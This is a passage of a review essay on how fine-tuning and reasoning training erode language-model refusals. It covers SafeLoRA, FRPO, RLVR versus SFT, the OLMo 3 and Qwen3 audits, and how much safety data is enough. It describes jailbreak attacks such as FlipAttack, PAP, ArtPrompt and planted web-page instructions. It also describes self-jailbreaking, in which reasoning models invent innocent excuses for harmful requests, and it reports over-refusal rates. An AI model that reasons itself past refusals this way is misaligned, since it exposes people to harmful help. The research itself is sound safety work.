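In the original results, 86.67% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and SafeLoRA reduced that to 6.67%. It also lowered the average harm score from 2.25 to 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, though an average of 2.25 suggests that many of the answers without a refusal phrase were fairly harmless. A general quality score rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. SafeLoRA had less to repair in the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because fine-tuning on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate raised the share of answers without a refusal phrase by only about 3 percentage points. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned that model on harmless dialogue summaries, SafeLoRA lowered this share only from 7.3% to 7.0%, and reduced the summary score from 49.0 to 47.6.

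Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on their own four models. The table shows each method's most accurate copy for the two tasks that require written reasoning.

| Task and model | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Unsafe rate, LoRA | Unsafe rate, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 4B | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
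| GSM8K, Qwen 8B | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Science10k, Llama 1B | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Science10k, Llama 8B | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Science10k, Qwen 4B | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Science10k, Qwen 8B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

With ARC and BoolQ included, there are 16 combinations of model and task. SafeLoRA lowered accuracy in 11 of them. On safety and accuracy together, it dominated ordinary LoRA in five combinations, and ordinary LoRA dominated it in another five. Only the remaining six look like a tradeoff, with SafeLoRA safer but less accurate. Results this inconsistent are weak evidence of where the frontier between safety and accuracy is.

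### Starting from a model that forgets less

SafeLoRA and methods that change the fine-tuning itself work only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use them. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for example, limits how often safety gets worse across a set of safety examples, instead of controlling only the average loss on them. It reports better task performance and fewer safety regressions than the usual weighted mixture of task and safety losses.

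*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) proposes FRPO, a training method for the original developer that aims to produce a safe model that stays safe after others do ordinary fine-tuning on it. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model π. FRPO instead maximises the lowest average reward among the models Q that fine-tuning could reach, defined as those for which KL(Q ‖ π), averaged over prompts, is at most a limit ρ. It also keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

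Training against every possible Q would be impossible, but the worst one has a simple form. It reweights the model's answers as in Cho and colleagues' formula, but with the factor exp(−r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, so it favours the worst answers. For a fixed λ, the quantity to maximise for each prompt becomes

−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)],

where E is the average over the model's own answers. When λ is large, this is close to the average reward minus the variance of the reward divided by 2λ. The method therefore penalises inconsistency.

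Suppose one model earns a safety reward of 0.9 for every answer, while another earns 1 for 90% of its answers and 0 for the rest. Both average 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.9, but the second scores about 0.45, because fine-tuning could easily make its rare bad answers more common.

The researchers used FRPO and GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards an answer for scoring higher than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Both methods produced about equally safe models, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. The researchers also fine-tuned the Mistral models with 48 combinations of settings, and FRPO preserved more safety across that range.

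The model trained with FRPO still learned the new task. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the Mistral model trained with FRPO solved 56.2% of the mathematics problems, and the one trained with GRPO solved 55.5%. Their scores on general knowledge, instruction following and coding were within a point of each other. The model trained with TAR, an earlier method for making safety hard to remove, did much worse because it lost general ability when fine-tuned. FRPO was not the best method on every test. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a Llama 3 model trained to give incoherent answers to harmful requests kept more of its safety than the Qwen model trained with FRPO.

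### Forgetting or conflict

The evidence from narrow tasks suggests that models lose refusals because they forget their safety training, rather than because the tasks conflict with it. A ten-step warm-up gave the same score on summarising conversations with an unsafe rate of 3.8% instead of 23.4%, so the model didn't need the higher unsafe rate to learn the task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations that researchers have proposed, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour. These explanations also attribute the loss to fragile safety training rather than to a conflict between the task and safety.

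Sabbaghi and colleagues found the same kind of loss in an experiment that did not involve safety. They trained a Qwen model in mathematics with GRPO until it solved 73.0% of the problems in MATH-500, then fine-tuned it on code. Its mathematics score dropped to 42.3%. A version trained with FRPO dropped only to 64.5%, and the two versions scored 62.5% and 62.4% on coding. Nobody thinks that skill in mathematics conflicts with skill in programming, so a loss of refusals after training on code or mathematics is not particular evidence that those skills conflict with safety.

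Larger models also seem to lose less of their safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues found this in Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which they safety-trained and then fine-tuned on GSM8K. The models kept more of their safety when the researchers added a few safety examples to the GSM8K data. Leaving safety out of later training therefore risks weakening a model's safety, but how much is lost depends on the model, the size of the training steps and the depth of the original safety training.

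Training for general helpfulness is a harder case because it rewards full answers to all kinds of requests. Sabbaghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 15,000 varied prompts to make their Mistral models more helpful. Answers grew longer, and answers to harmful requests became more detailed. They compared one GRPO model and four FRPO models with different values of λ. The more helpful models were less safe, and the researchers describe the five as lying on a Pareto frontier. This looks more like a conflict between helpfulness and safety than anything in the narrow tasks. But the frontier includes only five versions of one small model, and the helpfulness training contained no safety data, so a better training mix might produce a model that beats all five on both measures.

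## Training models to reason and its effect on safety

Training a model to reason changes it more than fine-tuning it to summarise conversations does, because the model then writes out long chains of reasoning for harmful requests as well as for mathematics. Developers teach this mainly by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, often written by a stronger reasoning model, or by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

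### Worked examples or rewards

Cho and colleagues derived a formula for how RLVR changes safety and also tested eight trained models against the Qwen2.5 models they came from. Six had gone through RLVR on mathematics or code, and the other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, had learned to reason by SFT. The test consisted of 1,418 harmful requests: 1,000 from BeaverTails, 178 for hate speech, 100 about physical safety, 100 from Anthropic's data, and 40 on polarising topics such as immigration. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

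On average, RLVR lowered the unsafe rate by 3.2 percentage points, and SFT raised it by 24.8 points. The table shows each model's unsafe rate across all five sets combined.

| Starting model | Training | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics, second algorithm | 59.8% | 39.4% |
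| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average for RLVR is misleading because the whole improvement comes from the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests before RLVR and so had few refusals to lose. The other four models all became slightly less safe. The 4-point rise for the 32-billion-parameter chat model is too large to be due to chance. It comes almost entirely from BeaverTails, where the unsafe rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Even so, SFT on the same starting model raised the unsafe rate about four times as much in one case and more than eight times as much in the other.

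The SFT models also gained far more capability. The 32-billion-parameter chat model solved 13.3% of the AIME24 problems before RLVR and 16.7% after, a difference of one problem, while the SFT models OpenThinker and s1.1 solved 60.0% and 53.3%. The comparison therefore doesn't hold capability fixed, and an RLVR model that solved 60% of the problems might have lost more safety. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model is better evidence that RLVR can add skill with little loss of safety. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, and its unsafe rate rose by only 2.6 points. But that model had not been through chat training, so it is weak evidence of how well RLVR preserves refusals.

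Most of the requests in Cho and colleagues' test sets are plain, although they describe the sets as adversarial. They sent each request with a minimal prompt telling the model to think step by step, and found that a different prompt changed the harmfulness scores. The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of RLVR weakens refusal of plain requests much less than SFT on another model's reasoning does, but it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

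### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar difference for ordinary skills. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, with different settings, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Among models with the same score on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their performance on six older benchmarks than those trained by SFT. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses elsewhere.

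Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Let p be the model's distribution over answers to a problem, and let P be the total probability of its correct answers. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale the rest, we get a new distribution q\*. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

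KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ q\*) + log(1/P).

The last term is the same for every q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so q\* is the closest to p of all distributions that are always correct.

Suppose a model solves a problem by its usual method 30% of the time, solves it by another method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 60% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves the usual method with probability 75% and the other with 25%. The KL divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.4), or about 0.9. If SFT teaches the model to use only the second method, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If it teaches a solution the model would have written once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is about 6.9. All three resulting models solve the problem every time, but the last has moved much further from the original.

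Reinforcement learning repeats a softer version of this filtering at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that it converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model. Their proof assumes that the achievable models form a convex set, which is not true of real neural networks.

The researchers tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. SFT taught one arbitrary set of correct labels, while reinforcement learning let the network settle on any correct answers. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. When the researchers calculated the correct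 labels closest to the original network's outputs and used them for SFT, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from how close the trained network stays to the original, which SFT can match with the right examples.

In language models, the same measure explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. None of the older benchmarks contained harmful requests, so applying the result to refusals requires assuming that it holds for them too.

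In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) included harmful requests in their tests. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then measured the average change in their scores on five other tests, two of which covered safety. The table shows the changes for the larger Llama model in percentage points.

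| Task | Gain on task, SFT | Gain on task, RLVR | Loss on other tests, SFT | Loss on other tests, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic game | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern with smaller losses. The figures average safety with other skills, so a gain elsewhere could hide a small loss of safety, but probably not a large one.

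RLVR caused little forgetting because the model kept learning from its own current answers. SFT also caused little forgetting when researchers collected new answers from the model before each pass through the data. The KL penalty in RLVR probably doesn't explain the results. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

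SFT on correct answers collected only once, from the starting model, still caused severe forgetting. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory well, because those answers are samples from q\*. But the trained model did not stay near q\*. After SFT on instruction following, the smallest Llama model had a KL divergence of 52.4 from its starting point, compared with 2.6 after RLVR. Training on samples from q\* is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if it moves the model too far. Across these experiments, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence is only a rough guide to how much a model will forget.

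Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to erase old knowledge when the new task was far from anything the model already did. The months of training that turn a chat model into a strong reasoner may be such a case, but neither study trained a model for nearly that long.

### OLMo 3, stage by stage

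The developers of OLMo 3, a family of open models, released copies from successive stages of training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used these copies to track how safety changed during post-training. All have 7 billion parameters and come from one pretrained model. The Instruct branch produces an ordinary chat model and the Think branch produces a reasoning model. Both branches go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers sent the models 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and a Claude model judged the final answers.

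| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Post-training as a whole made both branches much safer, mostly through SFT. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning lowered it again, except for the Instruct model on AILuminate. The final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model on both collections, by margins too large to be due to chance. SORRY-Bench's own judge gave much higher unsafe rates for the final models, 24.1% for Instruct and 34.6% for Think, but the order was the same.

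These figures fit the idea that reinforcement learning is less harmful to safety. The gap between the branches was widest after SFT or DPO, and in the Think branch reinforcement learning cut the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench by more than a third.

Comparing the Think and Instruct models can't show that learning to reason made the Think model less safe, because the two branches were trained on different data with different objectives. If the Instruct branch's SFT data contained more refusals, for example, the Think model would have been less safe even if reasoning had no effect. The same problem affects comparisons between stages, since the rise after DPO could come from the method or from the examples the developers used. A causal test would train both branches on the same safety data and add reasoning examples to only one.

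OLMo 3's developers also released five models, called RL-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%. The rate fell to 10.3% after reinforcement learning on instruction following, 20.2% on a mixture of tasks, 25.7% on code and 35.1% on mathematics, but rose to 55.7% on general tasks. These results show that the effect of reinforcement learning on safety depends heavily on the tasks and rewards. They are not evidence of safety forgetting, because the models had no earlier refusal training to forget.

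### Reasoning past a refusal

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examines what reasoning models write before they give a harmful answer. Often the model writes that the request is harmful, then adds an innocent explanation that the user never offered, such as that the user may be testing a shop's security or writing a story. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking. In the earlier example of the library chatbot, the reader would just ask for the murderer's name, and the chatbot would write in its reasoning that the reader might be the translator.

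They tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT's 313 plain harmful requests. The original models gave unsafe answers to less than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. Huang and colleagues measured a similar but smaller increase in s1.1-32B. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, which leaves many failures unexplained. The judge scored answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5, with a low threshold of 2 for counting an answer as unsafe.

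The models did not learn these excuses directly from the reasoning data. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 examples, and when Yong and Bach searched those examples for common self-jailbreaking phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", they found none.

Some of the unsafe models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, which conflicts with Cho and colleagues' finding that RLVR changed safety little. The two studies used different requests and thresholds, and Yong and Bach limited the models' reasoning to 500 tokens, but the amount of training may matter more than these differences. The RLVR model in the 32-billion-parameter comparison had hardly improved at mathematics, and a model changed more by reinforcement learning could also refuse less. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring unsafe rates at regular intervals during one long RLVR run.

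The models could still recognise harm. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

To find out what had changed, the researchers studied s1.1-7B's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They found one direction in those numbers associated with complying and another with judging a request harmful. At the end of a harmful request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already scored high on compliance, while the chat model it came from scored low. During the reasoning, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. Both scores barely moved when the researchers made the model rewrite the sentence until it contained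 no excuse. Artificially raising the perceived-harm score after a self-jailbreaking sentence brought back refusals.

Yong and Bach argue that this differs from ordinary forgetting because the model can still identify requests it should refuse. But reasoning training could weaken a model's tendency to refuse without affecting its ability to identify harmful requests. The high compliance score before any reasoning fits that explanation, as does the effect of adding 50 safety examples to s1.1-7B's reasoning data. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests with no measured loss in reasoning. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, so excuses don't always lead to harmful answers. They seem most harmful in a model that already tends to comply.

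### The same weights with thinking on and off

If written reasoning itself makes a model less safe, turning it off should make the model safer. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so they allow a cleaner comparison than the OLMo 3 branches. Latif and colleagues sent the same 1,636 requests to four sizes of Qwen3 in each mode. The table gives the unsafe rate for final answers.

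| Size | Thinking off | Thinking on | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | 5.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.1 |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 |

The unsafe rate rose at all four model sizes. The researchers also compared the two modes on each request that got a final answer in both. The differences were statistically significant for the three smaller models. The evidence is weaker for the largest, where chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about one time in 19.

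The increase in compliance from thinking appears to shrink as models grow, but that depends on which judge scores the responses. When SORRY-Bench's own judge scored responses to its requests, thinking raised compliance by 14 points in the smallest model and by about 22 points in each of the other three. The two judges' scores agree on the direction of the effect but not on whether larger models avoid it.

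The effect was larger when both the reasoning and the answer were judged. Turning thinking on raised the share of responses with harmful content in either part by 5 to 13 percentage points. Part of that increase is almost automatic, since a model that writes more has more chances to write something harmful. The increase still matters for open models, because their users can read the reasoning.

Comparing a model's answers with thinking on and off measures the effect of thinking before answering, rather than the effect of reasoning training. Both modes use weights that have already been through that training, so any general harm it did to refusals would appear in both sets of results. The developers may also have used more safety data for one mode than the other. If so, the gap between modes would reflect that choice, and more safety data for the thinking mode might close it.

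Most of these requests were plainly worded, but Latif and colleagues also reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 ways, including changes of style, persuasion, translation and ciphers. With the most effective rewording for each model, the models complied with 98% to 99% of requests with thinking on and 93% to 95% with it off. Thinking made little difference there because the models rarely refused in either mode.

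### When longer thinking helps

OpenAI's researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about their own reasoning models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computing the models used for reasoning. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks. In some tests, the attacker tried to make the model answer a mathematics problem wrongly by writing a passage that the model had been told to ignore. In another, the model answered questions using a web page on which the attacker had planted instructions. The attacks usually worked less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero.

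These tasks have clear rules, so a model that checks its work can tell what it is supposed to do. The results were mixed for requests to help with misuse. An automated attacker that kept rephrasing a forbidden request often found a version that the policy did not clearly rule out, and more reasoning did not reliably stop it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies the law better with more time but can't fix gaps in the law. They list several things a model needs to resist attacks, including rules that cover the case and knowledge of those rules. Longer thinking helps only with applying the rules.

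More reasoning can also help an attacker at first. In some of the OpenAI tests, attacks succeeded more often as the model reasoned longer, then less often. The researchers attribute the initial rise to the model needing a certain amount of reasoning before it can follow the attacker's instructions.

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, September 2026) reports that longer reasoning causes "alignment collapse". The study tested 520 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then disguised using three published attacks. Qwen3-8B and GLM4.6 refused nearly 100% of the plain requests, whether thinking was on or off. The table shows how often they refused the disguised versions.

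| Attack | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | GLM4.6, thinking off | GLM4.6, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| PAP | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

The largest drops came from FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of the request. Thinking may have made the models better at unscrambling it, so some of the earlier apparent refusals could have been failures to understand. This can't explain the smaller drops from PAP, which relies on persuasion and leaves the request readable.

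The phrase "alignment collapse" is too strong for much of the other evidence in the paper. The paper's main measure of alignment is how much accuracy a model loses on mathematics and logic problems when the researchers add distracting text. Without thinking, Qwen3-14B solved 31.7% of the AIME24 problems, and 28.8% when an irrelevant story was added to them. With thinking, it solved 49.2% and 32.9%. It lost a larger share of its accuracy with thinking on, but it was still more accurate than the non-thinking version with the same distraction. These tests did not measure refusals.

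Wu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from the original request. At each step a language model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the text so far, so a longer chain of reasoning leaves less for the request. If this were the main cause, repeating the request after the reasoning should restore most of the refusals. For Qwen3-8B under FlipAttack, repeating the request raised the refusal rate from 57.4% to 64.6%, which reversed about a fifth of the drop caused by thinking. Attention may explain part of the loss, but most of it must have come from something else, such as the excuses that Yong and Bach describe.

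These results may differ from OpenAI's because the models were trained differently. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested several models against several types of attack and found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. This may be because a model with thorough safety training uses the extra reasoning to apply its rules, while a model trained mainly to solve problems uses it to find a way to complete the request. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning can also protect smaller open models.

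The protection from longer reasoning depends on whether attackers can see that reasoning. When they had access to the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the same kind of model less robust. A company that hides its model's reasoning could therefore make the model more robust by letting it reason for longer, but users can see every step if the developer releases the weights.

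## How much safety data is enough

Yong and Bach restored most of a reasoning model's refusals by adding 50 safety examples to its training data. To find out how much safety data a model needs, researchers can train copies that differ only in the amount they get. Plotting harmful answers, capability and over-refusal against that amount gives a dose-response curve, which shows where the safety gains flatten and where over-refusal starts to rise.

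### Raising the dose

Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. One reward model scored the answers for safety and another for helpfulness. As safety data increased, the average safety score rose sharply and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed constant. Meta's researchers suspected that helpfulness held up because they already had plenty of data for it.

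False refusals rose with the amount of safety data, but even with all of it they reached only about 0.05% on ordinary requests. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. For example, when Meta asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, the version trained with 1% of the safety data wrongly described a stir-fry, and the version with 50% called the question inappropriate and offensive. Such failures barely change an average over ordinary requests, so a constant helpfulness score doesn't rule out over-refusal.

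Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, used far less data, adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Most of the safety examples were refusals written by GPT-3.5. Without safety data, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

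Adding 2,000 safety examples to the training data barely changed the model's capability. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ, from 34.8% to 34.6% on a science test, and from 79.7% to 79.3% on a test of physical common sense. But the model trained with those examples was overly cautious in responding to more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few harmless questions that look harmful.

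*Refuse without Refusal* separates the amount of safety data from its wording. It trains Llama-3.1-8B on bare refusals, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. The table shows how often each version answered harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Safety examples | Bare refusals | Reasons only | Refusals with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| 512 | 32% | 71% | 37% |
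| 1,024 | 25% | 67% | 36% |

None of these versions complied with more than 6% of the requests in either of two sets of plain harmful requests. Training on bare refusals had therefore provided nearly all of its safety benefit by 256 examples, but adding more kept making the model less useful. With 2,048 bare refusals, the model answered only 18% of the harmless questions. Over-refusal did not grow with the amount of data when the model was trained on reasons alone.

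### Taking safety data away

Developers can also test the effect of safety data by removing it from a finished mixture. *Tulu 3* (2024), the training report for a family of open models, includes this test for the SFT stage. Safety datasets supplied about 111,000 of the 939,000 SFT prompts, or 12%. When the developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model without them, its average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7.

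Safety data had little effect on the model's other skills. The 11 remaining scores averaged 57.1 with it and 56.5 without it. Without safety data, the model scored slightly higher on the MATH benchmark (32.6 instead of 31.5) and slightly lower on coding and instruction following. The developers called safety "orthogonal" to the other skills, which fits these results. They also found that harmless prompts resembling unsafe ones helped prevent over-refusal.

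The full model's safety average dropped to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, although the DPO prompts also included safety data. The removal test covered only SFT, so it can't show how much safety data the later stages needed.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports a similar removal for AI agents that operate a computer. Every version had the same number of SFT steps.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
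|---|---|---|
| Capability examples only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Capability and risk-handling examples | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Capability, risk-handling and 81 refusal examples | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Training only on tasks did not give the best available trade-off between safety and capability, since the full mixture dominates it. However, task completion was 3.5 points lower with the 81 refusals than with the same mixture without them. When the number of training steps is fixed, training on refusals leaves fewer steps for everything else, so longer training might recover that loss.

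### A thousand examples for reasoning models

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small, carefully chosen dataset could make reasoning models safe. They collected about 41,000 distinct harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

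They then fine-tuned five reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from Qwen and Llama. In the table, safety is the average share of safe answers on four tests, and reasoning is the average score on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
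| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety improved by 40 points on average, and reasoning fell by about 1 point, far less than the drop in Xie and colleagues' model on the same dataset.

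Over-refusal was a bigger problem. On XSTest, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models refused about 31% of the harmless questions after training. Wang and colleagues give no rate from before training, but Sun and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model suggest a steep rise.

Data quality mattered more than quantity. Going from 1,000 SafeChain examples to the full 40,000 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety only from 67.1% to 70.6%. Training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples with middling grades gave 83.9%, and training on the 1,000 best gave 93.3%. The best format also depended on the model. This reasoning model was only 79.2% safe when trained on STAR-1 without the written reasoning, but an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size was safer when trained without the reasoning (97.5%) than with it (93.8%).

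### Thirty prompts

Latif and colleagues, who audited OLMo 3 and Qwen3, tried to restore safety in a small open reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Their method, ESPG, uses an evolution strategy, which improves a model by testing random changes to its weights.

In each round, the method makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to each. Every copy answers ten of the prompts, and a Claude model grades the answers, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The method combines the noise from all the copies into a direction g, giving more weight to copies that scored well, and updates the weights θ to

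θ + α · g − αλ · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting model. The last term pulls the weights back towards the start. With the researchers' settings, αλ is 0.005, so each round undoes 0.5% of the distance moved so far. During training, the model also saw a system prompt about safety, which the researchers removed for the final test.

They tested each model on 200 new harmful requests, with eight answers to each, and on 200 mathematics problems.

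| Model | Training prompts | Unsafe rate | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | none | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategy without the pull | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG brought VibeThinker's unsafe rate close to 10.5%, the rate of the Qwen chat model it was built from, and the model solved just one fewer problem. The dataset had only thirty prompts, but the method had used about 45,000 graded answers as feedback by round 150, when it produced the selected version.

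How much data is enough also depends on the training algorithm. In exploratory runs with GRPO, the unsafe rate was 21.3% after training on 30 prompts, which was worse than with no training, and 16.6% after training on 800. GRPO compares eight answers to the same request, so the model learns nothing when the safety prompt makes it refuse all eight times. The runs did not use matched budgets, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

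Latif and colleagues list serious limits. They trained one model once with each method, used the same Claude model to grade training and testing, and had tried earlier versions on the test requests. They also did not measure over-refusal. Their only check on harmless requests used 32, 15 of which were in the training set, and they say a separate test such as XSTest is necessary. ESPG may therefore have reduced harmful answers partly by making the model refuse more of everything.

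### Where the curve bends

In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, harmful answers to plain requests tend to fall steeply over the first few hundred safety examples and level off somewhere below about 1,000. Over-refusal starts before that point. If the data consist only of refusals, over-refusal keeps rising after safety stops improving, so a developer who adds data until the last harmful answer disappears will probably make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

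The number of safety examples at the bend depends on what else is in the training data. The largest safety set was 2,000 examples in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment and about 100,000 in Meta's, but each made up roughly a tenth of the mixture. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, suggests that the share matters. Its developers added many more refusals but no more general data, so the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, though they measured it on only 34 harmless prompts. Model size also matters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to be comparably safe.

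Adding more safety data can make a model less safe if the data is bad. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests, but adding more examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe, perhaps because many of those examples were noisy or poorly chosen.

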